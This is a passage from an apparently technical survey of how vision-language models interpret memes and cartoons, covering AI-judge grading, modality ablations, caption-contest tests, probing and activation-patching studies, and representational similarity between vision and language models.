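Open answers avoid the problem of lucky guesses, but having people grade them is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o and found a reason to distrust its scores. They compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed in their training. A version that had first learned to imitate another model's written reasoning scored 3.66 on open answers, while one that had skipped this step scored 3.22. On multiple choice, the first version scored 28% and the second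 74%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation had made the answers long and neatly structured, with several, sometimes contradictory, readings of the same picture, and that GPT-4o scored these answers as deeper than they were.

This is plausible, since an answer that offers four readings is more likely to include the right one. But the conclusion assumes that multiple choice is the better measure. The model scored 46% before any of this training, so imitation also made it worse at picking an option, and a model could lose that skill without getting worse at explaining pictures. One could check by trimming the answers to the same length and having GPT-4o mark them again. Earlier work had found GPT-4o's marks 96.5% consistent with people's on this test, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards wordy answers if few of the answers compared were wordy.

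*MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) left less room for padding by having nine models explain each of 1,000 South Asian memes in a single sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the explanations from 1 to 5, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those of three human raters, where 1 would mean identical order. However, Gemini was somewhat harsher than the human raters on weak answers. It gave GPT-5 Nano's explanations of Bengali memes an average of 1.98, compared with 2.40 from the human raters. An AI judge like this can probably rank models, but its absolute scores need caution.

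A checklist gives the judge less freedom. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has about twelve yes/no requirements for each of 1,253 Chinese and English memes, such as naming the right character. An answer meets a requirement only if Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 both judge that it does. Cohen's kappa between the pair's verdicts and human ones was 0.81, close to the 0.84 between two people. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

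Longer answers still have an advantage under this system, because an answer that mentions more will meet more requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro converted the human explanations into checklists, marked the answers and came first in the ranking. The second judge limits any favouritism in the marking, and the two judges' separate rankings of the 26 models were almost identical. Neither the second judge nor this agreement would reveal a checklist whose wording happens to suit Gemini's way of explaining things, although people reviewed some of the checklists.

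### Which part of a meme carries the meaning

Most memes combine a picture with a few words, so a model might work out the joke from the words alone. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on whole memes, on the text alone, and on the picture alone, after software had erased the text and filled in the gaps. The task was to identify whether each meme contained a given kind of figurative meaning, such as irony.

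The results are F1 scores. For irony, F1 combines the share of the model's "ironic" answers that were correct with the share of ironic memes that it found. The score is low if either share is low. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had the best average. The last column gives the score for answering "yes" every time, calculated from the number of memes with each label.

| Figurative meaning | Whole meme | Picture only | Text only | Always "yes" |
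|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (political memes) | 65 | 23 | 62 | 56 |
| Sarcasm (general memes) | 63 | 43 | 60 | 63 |
| Animals or things as people, or people as animals | 54 | 55 | 17 | 35 |
| Exaggeration | 62 | 61 | 38 | 52 |
| Allusion | 65 | 66 | 54 | 52 |
| Contrast | 77 | 75 | 68 | 41 |
| Metaphor (political memes) | 62 | 42 | 31 | 54 |
| Metaphor (general memes) | 71 | 51 | 56 | 67 |

The model detects irony and sarcasm mainly from the words. It detects exaggeration, and animals that act like people, mainly from the picture. Either the words or the picture alone is nearly enough to detect contrast, but metaphor requires both. (The paper's introduction describes irony as visually grounded, but its scores and conclusion indicate that the model relies mainly on the words.) Metaphor is therefore the best of these categories for testing whether a model combines words and pictures, and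 a model may score high on sarcastic memes while making little use of the picture.

On sarcasm, the model did no better than calling every meme sarcastic would, and neither did the other seven models, which all scored between 62 and 64. On general metaphors, the eight models scored 67 to 71, while answering "yes" every time would score 67. Some of the drop when one part of a meme is missing may also come from the model answering "yes" less often, because all the models assigned more figurative labels to whole memes than to their parts.

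Zhou and colleagues tested eight models from three families and found a bias toward figurative readings. The largest model in each family assigned at least one figurative meaning to nearly all of the 495 memes that human annotators had marked as having none. One of these memes shows a determined toddler with the words "Planning like a boss". Gemma 3 12B called it sarcastic, on the grounds that planning is often chaotic in reality. Finding a meaning that the picture does not call for is nearly the opposite of listing its features without interpreting them.

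Two people also rated the models' explanations of 90 memes. The explanations scored highest on covering the text and lower on covering the picture, and most models scored lowest on matching what the meme's author meant. In one meme, water spills before it reaches a glass, to show someone failing to take in information. The models correctly called the picture a metaphor but missed the spill, so they explained it as information being absorbed.

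### Replacing the picture with a description

Testing a model on both a picture and a written description of it, as in the desk example, can show whether the model fails because it misperceives the picture or because it can't make the inference or lacks background knowledge.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) built this comparison into a test based on the New Yorker's weekly caption contest. In the matching task, the model sees a cartoon and five captions. All five were contest finalists, but only one was written for that cartoon. One cartoon shows people with enormous coffee mugs, and its winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" The model has to notice that the mugs are too big and connect their size with a ridiculous amount of milk. A language model that saw only the captions scored 19.4%, about the 20% expected from guessing, so the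 captions alone don't reveal the answer.

The cleanest comparison holds the language model constant. T5-11B, a text-only model, scored 51.8% with cartoon descriptions generated by a program and 70.8% with descriptions written by people, so better descriptions raised its score by 19 points. Human judges also preferred the explanations based on human descriptions in 74.6% of pairs. The headline comparison, between CLIP working from the cartoons themselves (62.3%) and GPT-4 working from human descriptions (84.5%), is less clean because the two systems differ in far more than their input.

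Models given good descriptions of the cartoons still did worse than people. People who looked at the cartoons scored 94%, and judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's in 67.7% of pairs. In one cartoon, two cave people sit in a hole and look at a man in a cave, and the caption has one of them say he's not a fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 thought the caption referred to the hole, but it referred to the cave. GPT-4 had been told about both, so a failure to recognize them in the image cannot explain the mistake.

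A description can also do some of the interpreting that is supposed to be left to the model. The people who described the cartoons wrote down what was unusual about each scene and linked it to relevant Wikipedia pages. Someone who writes "the mugs are absurdly large" has already picked out the detail the joke depends on. A model that gets the joke from this description may have been able to see the mugs in the image without realizing that they mattered. Descriptions can err the other way by leaving out a detail essential to the joke. Liang and colleagues note that turning pictures into text loses information when the joke depends on the layout or a small detail.

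Testing a model on several descriptions of the same picture would help show why it misses the implied meaning. For the desk, one description could list the brown leaves and the open calendar among thirty other things. A shorter one could mention only those two, and a third could also say that the calendar is a month out of date. If the model succeeds with the full list, its problem was seeing the details in the picture. If it succeeds only with the shorter description, it could not tell which details mattered, which is close to what people mean when they say that models list features without integrating them.

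Newer results suggest that visual perception limits the best models less than it once did. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) gave human descriptions of the cartoons to DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, which scored 74% on the matching task. OpenAI's o3 scored 83% from the cartoons themselves, o4-mini scored 75% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 56%. Because these are different models, the scores don't show how much a description would help any one of them. OpenAI's models may also have been trained on more of the magazine. The company has an agreement with the magazine's publisher, although Vural and colleagues note that this doesn't imply training on the contest captions.

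### Supplying the background

A description gives the model the visible facts. Researchers can also keep the image and supply background knowledge, to test whether the model lacks that knowledge. *MemeBench* was designed for this. One of its memes shows the ancient Chinese official Zhuge Liang holding an Oscar statuette while mourning Zhou Yu. The joke is that his grief is a performance worthy of an award. A model described the official and the statuette correctly, but did not recognize Zhuge Liang and interpreted the scene as political scheming.

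Wang and colleagues scored four parts of each explanation separately: the visible content, the identities of characters and their source works, the background facts, and the reasoning that makes the joke work. A model passes a part only if its explanation meets every requirement for that part, so these scores are strict in the same way as the true-false scores.

| Model | Visible content | Identities | Background | Reasoning | All four |
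|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 71.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 37.9% |

These results are from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All 26 models covered the visible content more reliably than the background. Failures on different parts also tended to occur on the same memes. If Gemini's failures on the four parts were independent, it would pass all four on about 37% of memes (0.923 × 0.746 × 0.697 × 0.767), but it passed them on 60.3%. It mostly either passed all four parts or failed several at once, as one would expect if every part depends on recognizing the reference.

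If models could not integrate details, many answers would name the right characters and give the right background but get the reasoning wrong. In the median model, only 2.2% of answers did this, while 13.0% named the characters without giving the background. This is good but not conclusive evidence against a general failure of integration. A model that picks out the right fact about Zhuge Liang may already have understood the joke. If the fact is missing, the model may not know it, or may know it but not have connected it with the picture. Asking the model about Zhou Yu's funeral in plain text would show whether it knows the fact.

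Wang and colleagues instead gave four models a search system that first looked up likely characters in a database and then searched the web. Gemini passed all four parts on 63.9% of memes with search, up from 60.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 47.8%, up from 40.9%. With search, Gemini passed 26.5% of the memes it had previously failed but failed 11.5% of those it had previously passed. Coverage of the visible content fell in all four models, by 9 points in a large Qwen model. Since the images were the same, the models probably saw them as well as before but left parts out once they had other material to write about.

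Dipto and colleagues supplied the background more directly, by adding a short note on each meme's cultural context. The average score from the AI judge rose from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5, and all 13 models improved on an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations. Weaker models gained much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true benefit of the notes is probably smaller, because the same group of annotators wrote both the notes and the reference explanations, and a note could contain half of the expected answer.

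The notes nevertheless did not correct most of the errors that Dipto and colleagues classified. Gemma 12B lacked cultural knowledge in 63% of its errors on Bengali memes, and the notes fixed only 22% of those. A short note may leave out what a weak model needs, or the model may fail to use it.

Dipto and colleagues also report that failures of visual grounding made up at most 2.2% of errors, and conclude that perception is not the main bottleneck. That conclusion depends on what counts as perception, because 41.3% of the errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations of English memes were misidentified people or references. A model that fails to recognize a famous cricketer may lack information about him, or it may have the information but fail to connect it with his face. Closer alignment between visual and linguistic representations could plausibly help with the second problem, but it could not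 supply missing information.

### Whose reading counts

The human scores in these comparisons depend heavily on who took the test. The 94% on New Yorker captions comes from three people, two of whom wrote the paper and one of whom was familiar with the project. When Vural and colleagues gave the matching task to people without special experience, they averaged 53%, while a professional captionist scored 100%. GPT-4o's 82.3% in the survey is about 12 points below the first group and 29 points above the inexperienced one. The groups answered different sets of questions, but the difference between their scores is large. Understanding a New Yorker cartoon evidently takes practice, and a model that misses one may be no worse than most readers.

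Asking which of two captions is funnier makes the problem worse. Vural and colleagues also used pairs compiled by other researchers, each matching a caption that the public had ranked in the 30s with one ranked between 300th and 309th. The professional agreed with the public 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In the study by Hessel and colleagues, a version of GPT-3 correctly predicted which captions the magazine's editors had chosen 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the three human testers. Scores on such tasks measure how well someone predicts a particular group's taste, so a model could understand both captions perfectly and still choose the less popular one.

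People also disagree about whether a meme is ironic at all. The annotators of the political memes in the study by Zhou and colleagues had a multi-rater kappa of only 0.42. In two cases, a model called a meme sarcastic, contrary to its official label, and both human raters found the model's explanation convincing. People seem to agree much more about what a meme refers to. When two people explained 150 of the memes in *MemeBench* without seeing the original explanations, 98% of the originals were fully or partly compatible with theirs.

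Written explanations are therefore fairer tests than labels such as "sarcastic" or "funnier", provided that the judge accepts more than one good answer. The photograph supports both the reading that the desk's owner is on holiday and the reading that the owner has quietly quit. It doesn't support the reading that the owner was too busy this week to water the plant, because the calendar still shows last month. The judge could accept any reading that no visible detail rules out.

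## Evidence from inside the models: what is encoded and what is used

When a model answers that a three-legged ostrich in an image has two legs, it may not have encoded the third leg, or it may have encoded the leg but not used that information in its answer. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers examine the vectors that the model computes before it answers. They train probes to test whether those vectors contain the true count, and they swap vectors between two runs of the model to test whether the count affects the answer.

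### What a probe can show

To build a probe for leg counts, a researcher shows the model thousands of pictures with known counts and records the vector at one layer and position for each picture. Without changing the model, the researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the count from the vector and tests the classifier on new pictures. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible count and picks the count with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers plus a constant. If the vector is (0.2, 3), the weights are (1, 0) for "two" and (0, 1) for "three", and the constants are zero, the scores are 0.2 and 3, so the probe predicts "three".

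Later layers may ignore the numbers on which the probe relies, so success on new pictures shows only that the information is available.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on drawings of labelled shapes joined by arrows. Some probes predicted the colour of shape A almost perfectly from a single patch, but only because they had learned to use whatever colours the patch contained. The researchers fixed this by adding drawings with no shape A, for which the right prediction was "absent". Another safeguard is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it still does well, it is learning the task from its training data rather than reading the answer from the model.

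A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or spread over many positions when the probe is applied to only one. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) lists two further cautions from earlier research. A fall in probe accuracy from one layer to another does not measure how much information the model has lost, and probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image unless researchers also remove the image.

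### What swapping states can show

Activation patching is the usual test of whether a model uses the information it encodes. A researcher runs the model on a picture of an ordinary ostrich and on the same picture with an extra leg, asking each time how many legs the bird has. The researcher then copies one vector from the edited run into the normal run and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer shifts towards "three", the copied vector influences the answer.

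The result depends on which vectors the researcher swaps. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes swapping vectors between a model's runs on pictures with normal and altered colours, where the correct answer for an altered picture might be "blue" and the familiar one "yellow". Swapping only the vector at the last position of the prompt did not change the answer, but swapping the vectors at every position did. The second result was nearly guaranteed, because the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received in the other run. The first is more informative because it suggests that the relevant visual information was still spread over other positions at that layer.

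The same study compared pictures on which models answered correctly with pictures on which they gave the familiar colour instead. Probes read the true colour about equally well in both groups. Across 3,451 combinations of model and picture, how strongly the model encoded the picture barely predicted whether it answered correctly (a score of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance).

### An extra leg, layer by layer

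Zhou and colleagues, who ran the blur tests, combined both methods on 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures from VLMBias, such as the two ostriches. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model with 36 layers, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

For each layer, Zhou and colleagues trained a probe to predict a count from 1 to 9 from the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The training pictures were 19,753 ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly. Among the edited pictures for which the model gave the familiar count, 49.8% had a probe in some intermediate layer that gave the true count a probability above 50%, before the familiar count took over in later layers. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. They considered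 only layers where the probes were over 90% accurate on held-out photographs, but when several layers are tested per picture, one of the probes will sometimes give the right count by chance. It would help to know how often the same probes give the edited count on unedited pictures, such as three legs for an ordinary ostrich.

Zhou and colleagues next measured whether the internal change went along with a change in the answer. Suppose the probe's score for "three" minus its score for "two" is −4 for the normal ostrich and −1 for the edited one, an internal change of 3. If the same difference in the model's output scores goes from −6 to −5.5, the output has changed by only 0.5. Across the 197 pairs, they fitted a slope for the change in output per standard deviation of internal change. It was 0.12 in layers 12 to 23 and 0.88 in layers 24 to 35, counting from layer 0.

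The late slope is not very surprising. At the last layer, the probe uses the same vector from which the model computes its answer, so their outputs can hardly differ. The weak slope in the middle layers matters more, since a probe could often recover the true count there, but that count had little connection with the output.

Zhou and colleagues copied the last-position vector from the edited run into the normal run, one layer at a time. Copying it at the middle layers barely changed the output. The average shift towards the true count was 0.067 just before layer 27, 0.223 just after it, and 0.301 at the end. Almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from its attention step, which brings in information from other positions.

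A swap at the final layer replaces everything from which the model computes its answer, so 0.301 is also the whole average effect of the edit. Layer 27 therefore accounts for about half of it. But the effect is tiny, multiplying the odds of "three" against "two" by only about 1.35. A model that favoured "two" by 50 to 1 would still favour it by 37 to 1. The experiment locates where this weak visual signal arrives but doesn't explain why it is so weak.

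The early swaps changed only the last position. The image tokens still came from the normal ostrich, and the attention in layer 27 presumably collected the two-legged version from them. So the weak effect of these swaps also does not show that the model ignores its earlier visual states.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the language-model part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLMBias pairs, rewarding correct counts. Accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then replaced the original model's layers with the trained ones, starting from the last. Most of the gain appeared once they had replaced the last 14 to 20 layers. Replacing only the middle layers brought accuracy to 24.3%. If the gain is real, the encoder and the adapter were already delivering enough information for most of these pictures. However, the training pairs came from the same collection as the test, so the model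 may have memorized some of the answers.

The late slope also appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA model, though Zhou and colleagues did the swaps only in the 3B model. The slope began at different layers across the models, so the layer 27 starting point applies to only one of them.

### Following the information from part to part

Other researchers have compared what probes can read at each stage with the model's final answers. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that their probes could solve two BlindTest tasks both from the encoder's output and after the adapter. They conclude that the language model has the information but fails to put it into words.

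*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tests of several basic skills on seven models, with shuffled labels as a control. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Skill | Probe on encoder | Probe after adapter | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Count one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
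| Name dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |

The large drop for breeds and species comes after the adapter. But Chandhok and colleagues trained each probe on labelled pictures of exactly these animals, while only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 tuning examples, or about 1,100, concerned dog breeds. The language model may have learned the word "Pekinese" and receive a vector that distinguishes Pekineses from other dogs without having learned to connect the two. This is a failure of functional alignment, and an obvious remedy is to train the connection better. A larger language model also helped. In LLaVA-NeXT, increasing its size from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, although probes on the encoder were about equally accurate in both versions.

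Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found a similar gap on six tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as judging depth or matching a point in one image to the same point in another. Reading the answer directly from the encoder worked far better than asking the full model, which performed near chance. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, and tuning the prompt helped only a little. Fu and colleagues place the bottleneck in the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. By contrast, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that on tasks that involve outlining objects, visual information builds up over the first two thirds of the language model, then drops steeply. The late layers may have stopped carrying detail that isn't needed to predict the next word.

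Scatter plots give the clearest sign of trouble in passing information from the vision encoder to the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on simple plots. Counting accuracy fell from 100% with one point to 0% with sixteen. Probes could read every point's coordinates from all three encoders with 100% accuracy. Inside LLaVA-OneVision's language model, probe accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. Inside InternVL3's, it stayed fairly high, and InternVL3 also listed coordinates almost perfectly. This suggests a link between probe accuracy inside the language model and task performance, but three models are too few to establish one.

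Supplying the correct coordinates in text helped the other two models considerably on these basic tasks, so their later arithmetic was mostly sound. But the coordinates made all three models worse at judging correlations or clusters among many points, where a list of coordinates is a poor substitute for the picture. Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples raised accuracy by 19 to 24 points, but only to between 78% and 86%.

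### How many errors come from not using the image

Most of these studies show that models make some errors because they don't use information available to them. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many errors are of this kind. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs.

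Their probe tests whether visual information is in a form that the language model can read. They take the vector of a visual token and use it to rank the whole vocabulary, applying the same step with which the language model normally chooses its next word. For a patch of a yellow car, the score is the fraction of competing colours that rank below "yellow", so beating three of four competitors gives 0.75. A small classifier then combines the scores from all the layers. A high score means that the visual vector already favours the right word when the language model's own ranking step is applied to it.

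By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were cases where the evidence was present but the model failed to use it. A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower limit for each share. Suppose, in round numbers, that the probe finds no evidence in 16% of the errors, and that it finds none in 70% of the same pictures when they blur or cover the object. They assume it would also find none in at least 70% of pictures whose evidence the model had truly failed to encode. Such pictures then make up at most 0.16/0.70, or 23%, of the errors, so at least 77% are failures of use. The actual limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

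The probe receives the object's location from human annotations, while the model has to find the object itself. The estimate would therefore count attending to the wrong car as a failure to use the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues also tested use directly by increasing the model's attention to the right region. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, so the probe does identify errors that are easier to correct. However, *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the image even when the model answers wrongly.

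### Recognizing a thing without recalling facts about it

To use an image, a model often has to connect it with knowledge it learned from text. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) isolated this step by asking seven models, including GPT-4V, the same factual questions in two ways. One version named the subject, such as Stonehenge, and came with a meaningless image. The other showed a photograph of the subject and referred only to "the image".

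They kept a question only if the model could identify what the picture showed and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They dropped questions that the model could answer from random pixels. Even so, accuracy averaged 84.70% with the name and 42.05% with the picture. On sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", it was 98.66% against 31.28%. The filter favours the named version somewhat, since it kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly when given the name, but this can hardly explain a gap of 67 points on sums.

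These models could name the thing in a picture, and could recall a fact about it when given the name, but often could not go from picture to fact in one step. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, calls this a two-hop problem. The language model must first form a representation of the thing in the picture and then recall what it knows about it. If the representation forms only after the layers that recall facts, those layers cannot use it. When a question names Stonehenge, the word is present from the first layer, so the layers that recall facts can use it.

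Observations by Ashok and colleagues fit this account. In LLaVA, correct answers gained most of their probability in layers 15 to 25, and wrong ones often gained it later. Probes on the internal states flagged failures with over 92% accuracy and worked on other datasets without retraining. Neither result shows that late recognition causes the failure, which would take swaps like those Zhou and colleagues made. If it does, deeper alignment would be more likely to fix this failure than the others in this group, because a visual representation that resembled the word from the start would reach the fact-recalling layers in time. A simpler remedy might be to have the model describe the image before it answers.

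### When the encoder seems to lack the information

There is less evidence that the encoder is at fault, and most of it concerns relations. When Chandhok and colleagues tested whether one object was above, below, left of or right of another, probes on the encoders they tested were right only about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Chandhok and colleagues agree with *Eyes Wide Shut?* that this skill requires better encoders.

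But they trained their probes on the average of all the patch vectors in an image, which tends to lose the layout. If one patch vector represents a dog and another a bench, the average is the same whichever is on the left, unless the vectors also encode the arrangement. In examples that Chandhok and colleagues show from LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the models' final answers were right more often than the probes. A language model gets information about the image only through the encoder, so if its answers really beat the probe and it was not guessing, the encoder's output must have contained the information.

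Yoshida and colleagues found the same difficulty with arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, from eight options, but identified its direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Individual patches in the encoder contained little readable information about the arrows, though they clearly encoded the colour and shape of nodes. Information about the arrows became much easier to read in the language model, at the words in the question that named the two shapes. The encoder may therefore spread information about an arrow across patches, which the language model combines once the question identifies the relevant arrow. For direction, the language model seems to combine this information but still answers at close to chance.

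"Readable" is a fairly weak claim here, because Yoshida and colleagues counted any accuracy above chance as a success, and for image patches they took the best of many positions. With 200 test drawings for a two-way question, the best of several hundred patches could reach around 60% by luck alone.

They also tested whether the model uses the patches that their probes found informative, by overwriting those patches with an average vector. As a control, they overwrote the same number of random patches. In the encoder's last layer, overwriting the informative patches lowered accuracy on naming a node's shape by 55.7 points more than the control did, so the model does use those patches. The method cannot show whether the model uses information about the direction of arrows, because its accuracy on direction was already near chance and could not fall much further.

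Zhang (2026) reports in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* that a model's output often barely changes even when its encoder registers a change in the image. Zhang blurred only the region that a question asked about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six models, they barely changed on 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and the benchmark. On 83 such samples, probes on each model's encoder could tell blurred from sharp images 72% to 79% of the time, but the model's preferred word changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples.

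Zhang subtracts one figure from the other to get an "encoder–LLM gap", but they measure different things. A model can detect that a dog is blurry without identifying what the blur removed, and if it can still make out the dog, it should keep answering that there is one. The 83 samples were also ones to which Qwen3-VL had hardly reacted, so that model's low rate of changed answers follows from the selection. The more interesting result is that the models tended to react little to the same samples (a rank correlation of 0.40 on average), which may be due as much to the questions as to the models.

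### Probes for answers that ignore the picture

Vision-language models can give mirage answers, which confidently describe images that nobody sent. When an image is present, it is harder to tell whether the model reads it or gives the answer it would have invented anyway. *Mirage Probes* tests whether the model's internal states distinguish the two cases. The researchers reworded each question four times and ran every version with and without its image. They labelled a response mirage-like if it was nearly the same both times, and not mirage-like if the model objected to the missing image. They then trained probes on the states from the runs with the image, mainly in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

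For pairs of rewordings with the same picture but different labels, linear probes on the main sequence of states were right 57% to 75% of the time. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes therefore detected information beyond the wording, though in some comparisons only a little.

Another version of the probe used the difference between the states with and without the image, and did far better, with up to 98% accuracy. But the researchers made the labels by comparing the responses with and without the image, and the states included those of the responses. Nearly identical responses will have similar states, so this probe may have done little more than detect the similarity that the labels were based on.

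The researchers also found no mirage signal in the encoder or the adapter. This was inevitable for the reworded pairs, because both versions use the same picture, and an encoder that never receives the question produces the same vectors for both.

The paper proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text, and in the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. The evidence is that probes worked best on a set of radiology questions whose wording gave little away. The researchers call the idea a hypothesis and their results correlational. A better test would be to copy the relevant internal states into another run. If a false image drives the answer, the invented finding should appear there too.

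### Where the faults seem to lie

The failures do not all point to the same component.

| Failure | Most likely location | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the familiar number of legs | Language model, at least in the half of cases where probes found the true count | The count may never have arrived in the other half |
| Wrong colour, material or shape of an object | Language model, in most errors | The probe knew where to look |
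| Not naming a breed or species | Connection between adapter and language model | Probes had training that the model lacked |
| Misreading coordinates in a plot | Hand-off to the language model | Differs between models |
| Not recalling facts about a pictured thing | Language model, which may recognize the thing too late | Nobody has shown that the delay is the cause |
| Left or right, direction of an arrow | Possibly the encoder | Simple probes are poor at finding relations |

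The adapter rarely loses information. In the studies that probed both sides of it, information was nearly as readable after the adapter as before. The adapter may still pass on information in a form that the language model has not learned to use, which seems to be the case with the dog breeds. Deeper alignment could help there and perhaps with factual recall. It is unlikely to correct the ostrich error if the model encodes the true count in a readable form but outputs the familiar one.

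These conclusions come mostly from small open models. The leading companies don't give researchers the access needed to probe or swap their models' internal states, so these studies could examine only GPT-4V's answers. Most of the models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, with a few at 32 to 72 billion, and many date from 2023 to 2025. A fault in how Qwen2.5-VL-3B uses its visual states may be absent from a larger or newer model, or occur at a different layer.

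## Measurements of how similar visual and language representations are

Several of the failures inside models looked like trouble connecting a visual vector with a word. If a vision encoder and a language model already organized their representations in the same way before they were joined, the adapter would have little to do. Søgaard's account of how a model could get from text to reference also depends on such a match. Researchers have tested for it by comparing vision models trained without text with language models trained without images. They agree that the two kinds of model have more similar representations than chance would predict, but disagree about almost everything else, largely because the scores depend on the method of measurement.

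### The hypothesis and the argument for it

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a single representation of the world, even when they are trained on different data and with different objectives. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and under the hypothesis, good enough vision and language models should learn the same representation of the world behind them.

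Huh and colleagues expect the representations of different models to converge for three reasons. First, the more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow, which should keep large models from each learning a different, complicated representation.

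They also work out an idealized case. The world is a series of separate events, and a learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In the best solution, the dot product of two observations' vectors (the sum of the products of their numbers) equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ].

If a wilted plant and an out-of-date calendar each appear in 10% of offices, they would appear together in 1% of offices if they were unrelated. If they actually appear together in 5%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.6. For unrelated objects, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0. If every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, photographs occur together as often as the matching sentences do. A model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on sentences,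 each using dot products to represent these logarithms, would then end up with the same dot products and therefore the same geometry.

Real photographs and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that models can align only as far as the information in their data overlaps, but leave open whether this limit matters in practice. The overlap is large for colour, for example. They derived one arrangement of colours from co-occurrence in images and another from language models, and both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

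Huh and colleagues conclude that if the hypothesis were right, language models would have some grounding in the visual world without ever receiving an image, and the main benefit of captioned images might be to reduce the amount of training data needed.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods because the two models' vectors may differ in length, for example 1,024 numbers in one and 4,096 in the other, and their positions don't correspond. For each captioned image, they find the k nearest images in the vision model's representation and the k nearest captions in the language model's, and count the items that appear in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is that count divided by k, averaged over all the images.

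For example, suppose k is 2 and there are five captioned photographs, showing a wilted plant, a healthy plant, a mug, an empty office and a crowded office. The vision model might place the healthy plant and the mug nearest to the wilted plant, since all three are small things on a desk. The language model might place the healthy plant and the empty office nearest, since both captions are about neglect or its absence. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the wilted plant scores 0.5. If the other four photographs score 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average over all five is 0.5.

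With five items and two neighbours each, chance alone would give an overlap of 0.5, because two random choices of two neighbours from the four other items share one item on average. With n items and k neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1). Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, so chance was 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of each vision model with every layer of each language model and kept the best score for each pair. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it tended to match the vision models. The highest score was 0.16. This is sixteen times the chance level, but it also means that, on average, fewer than two of each picture's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with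 a lot left to explain.

### More pictures and newer models

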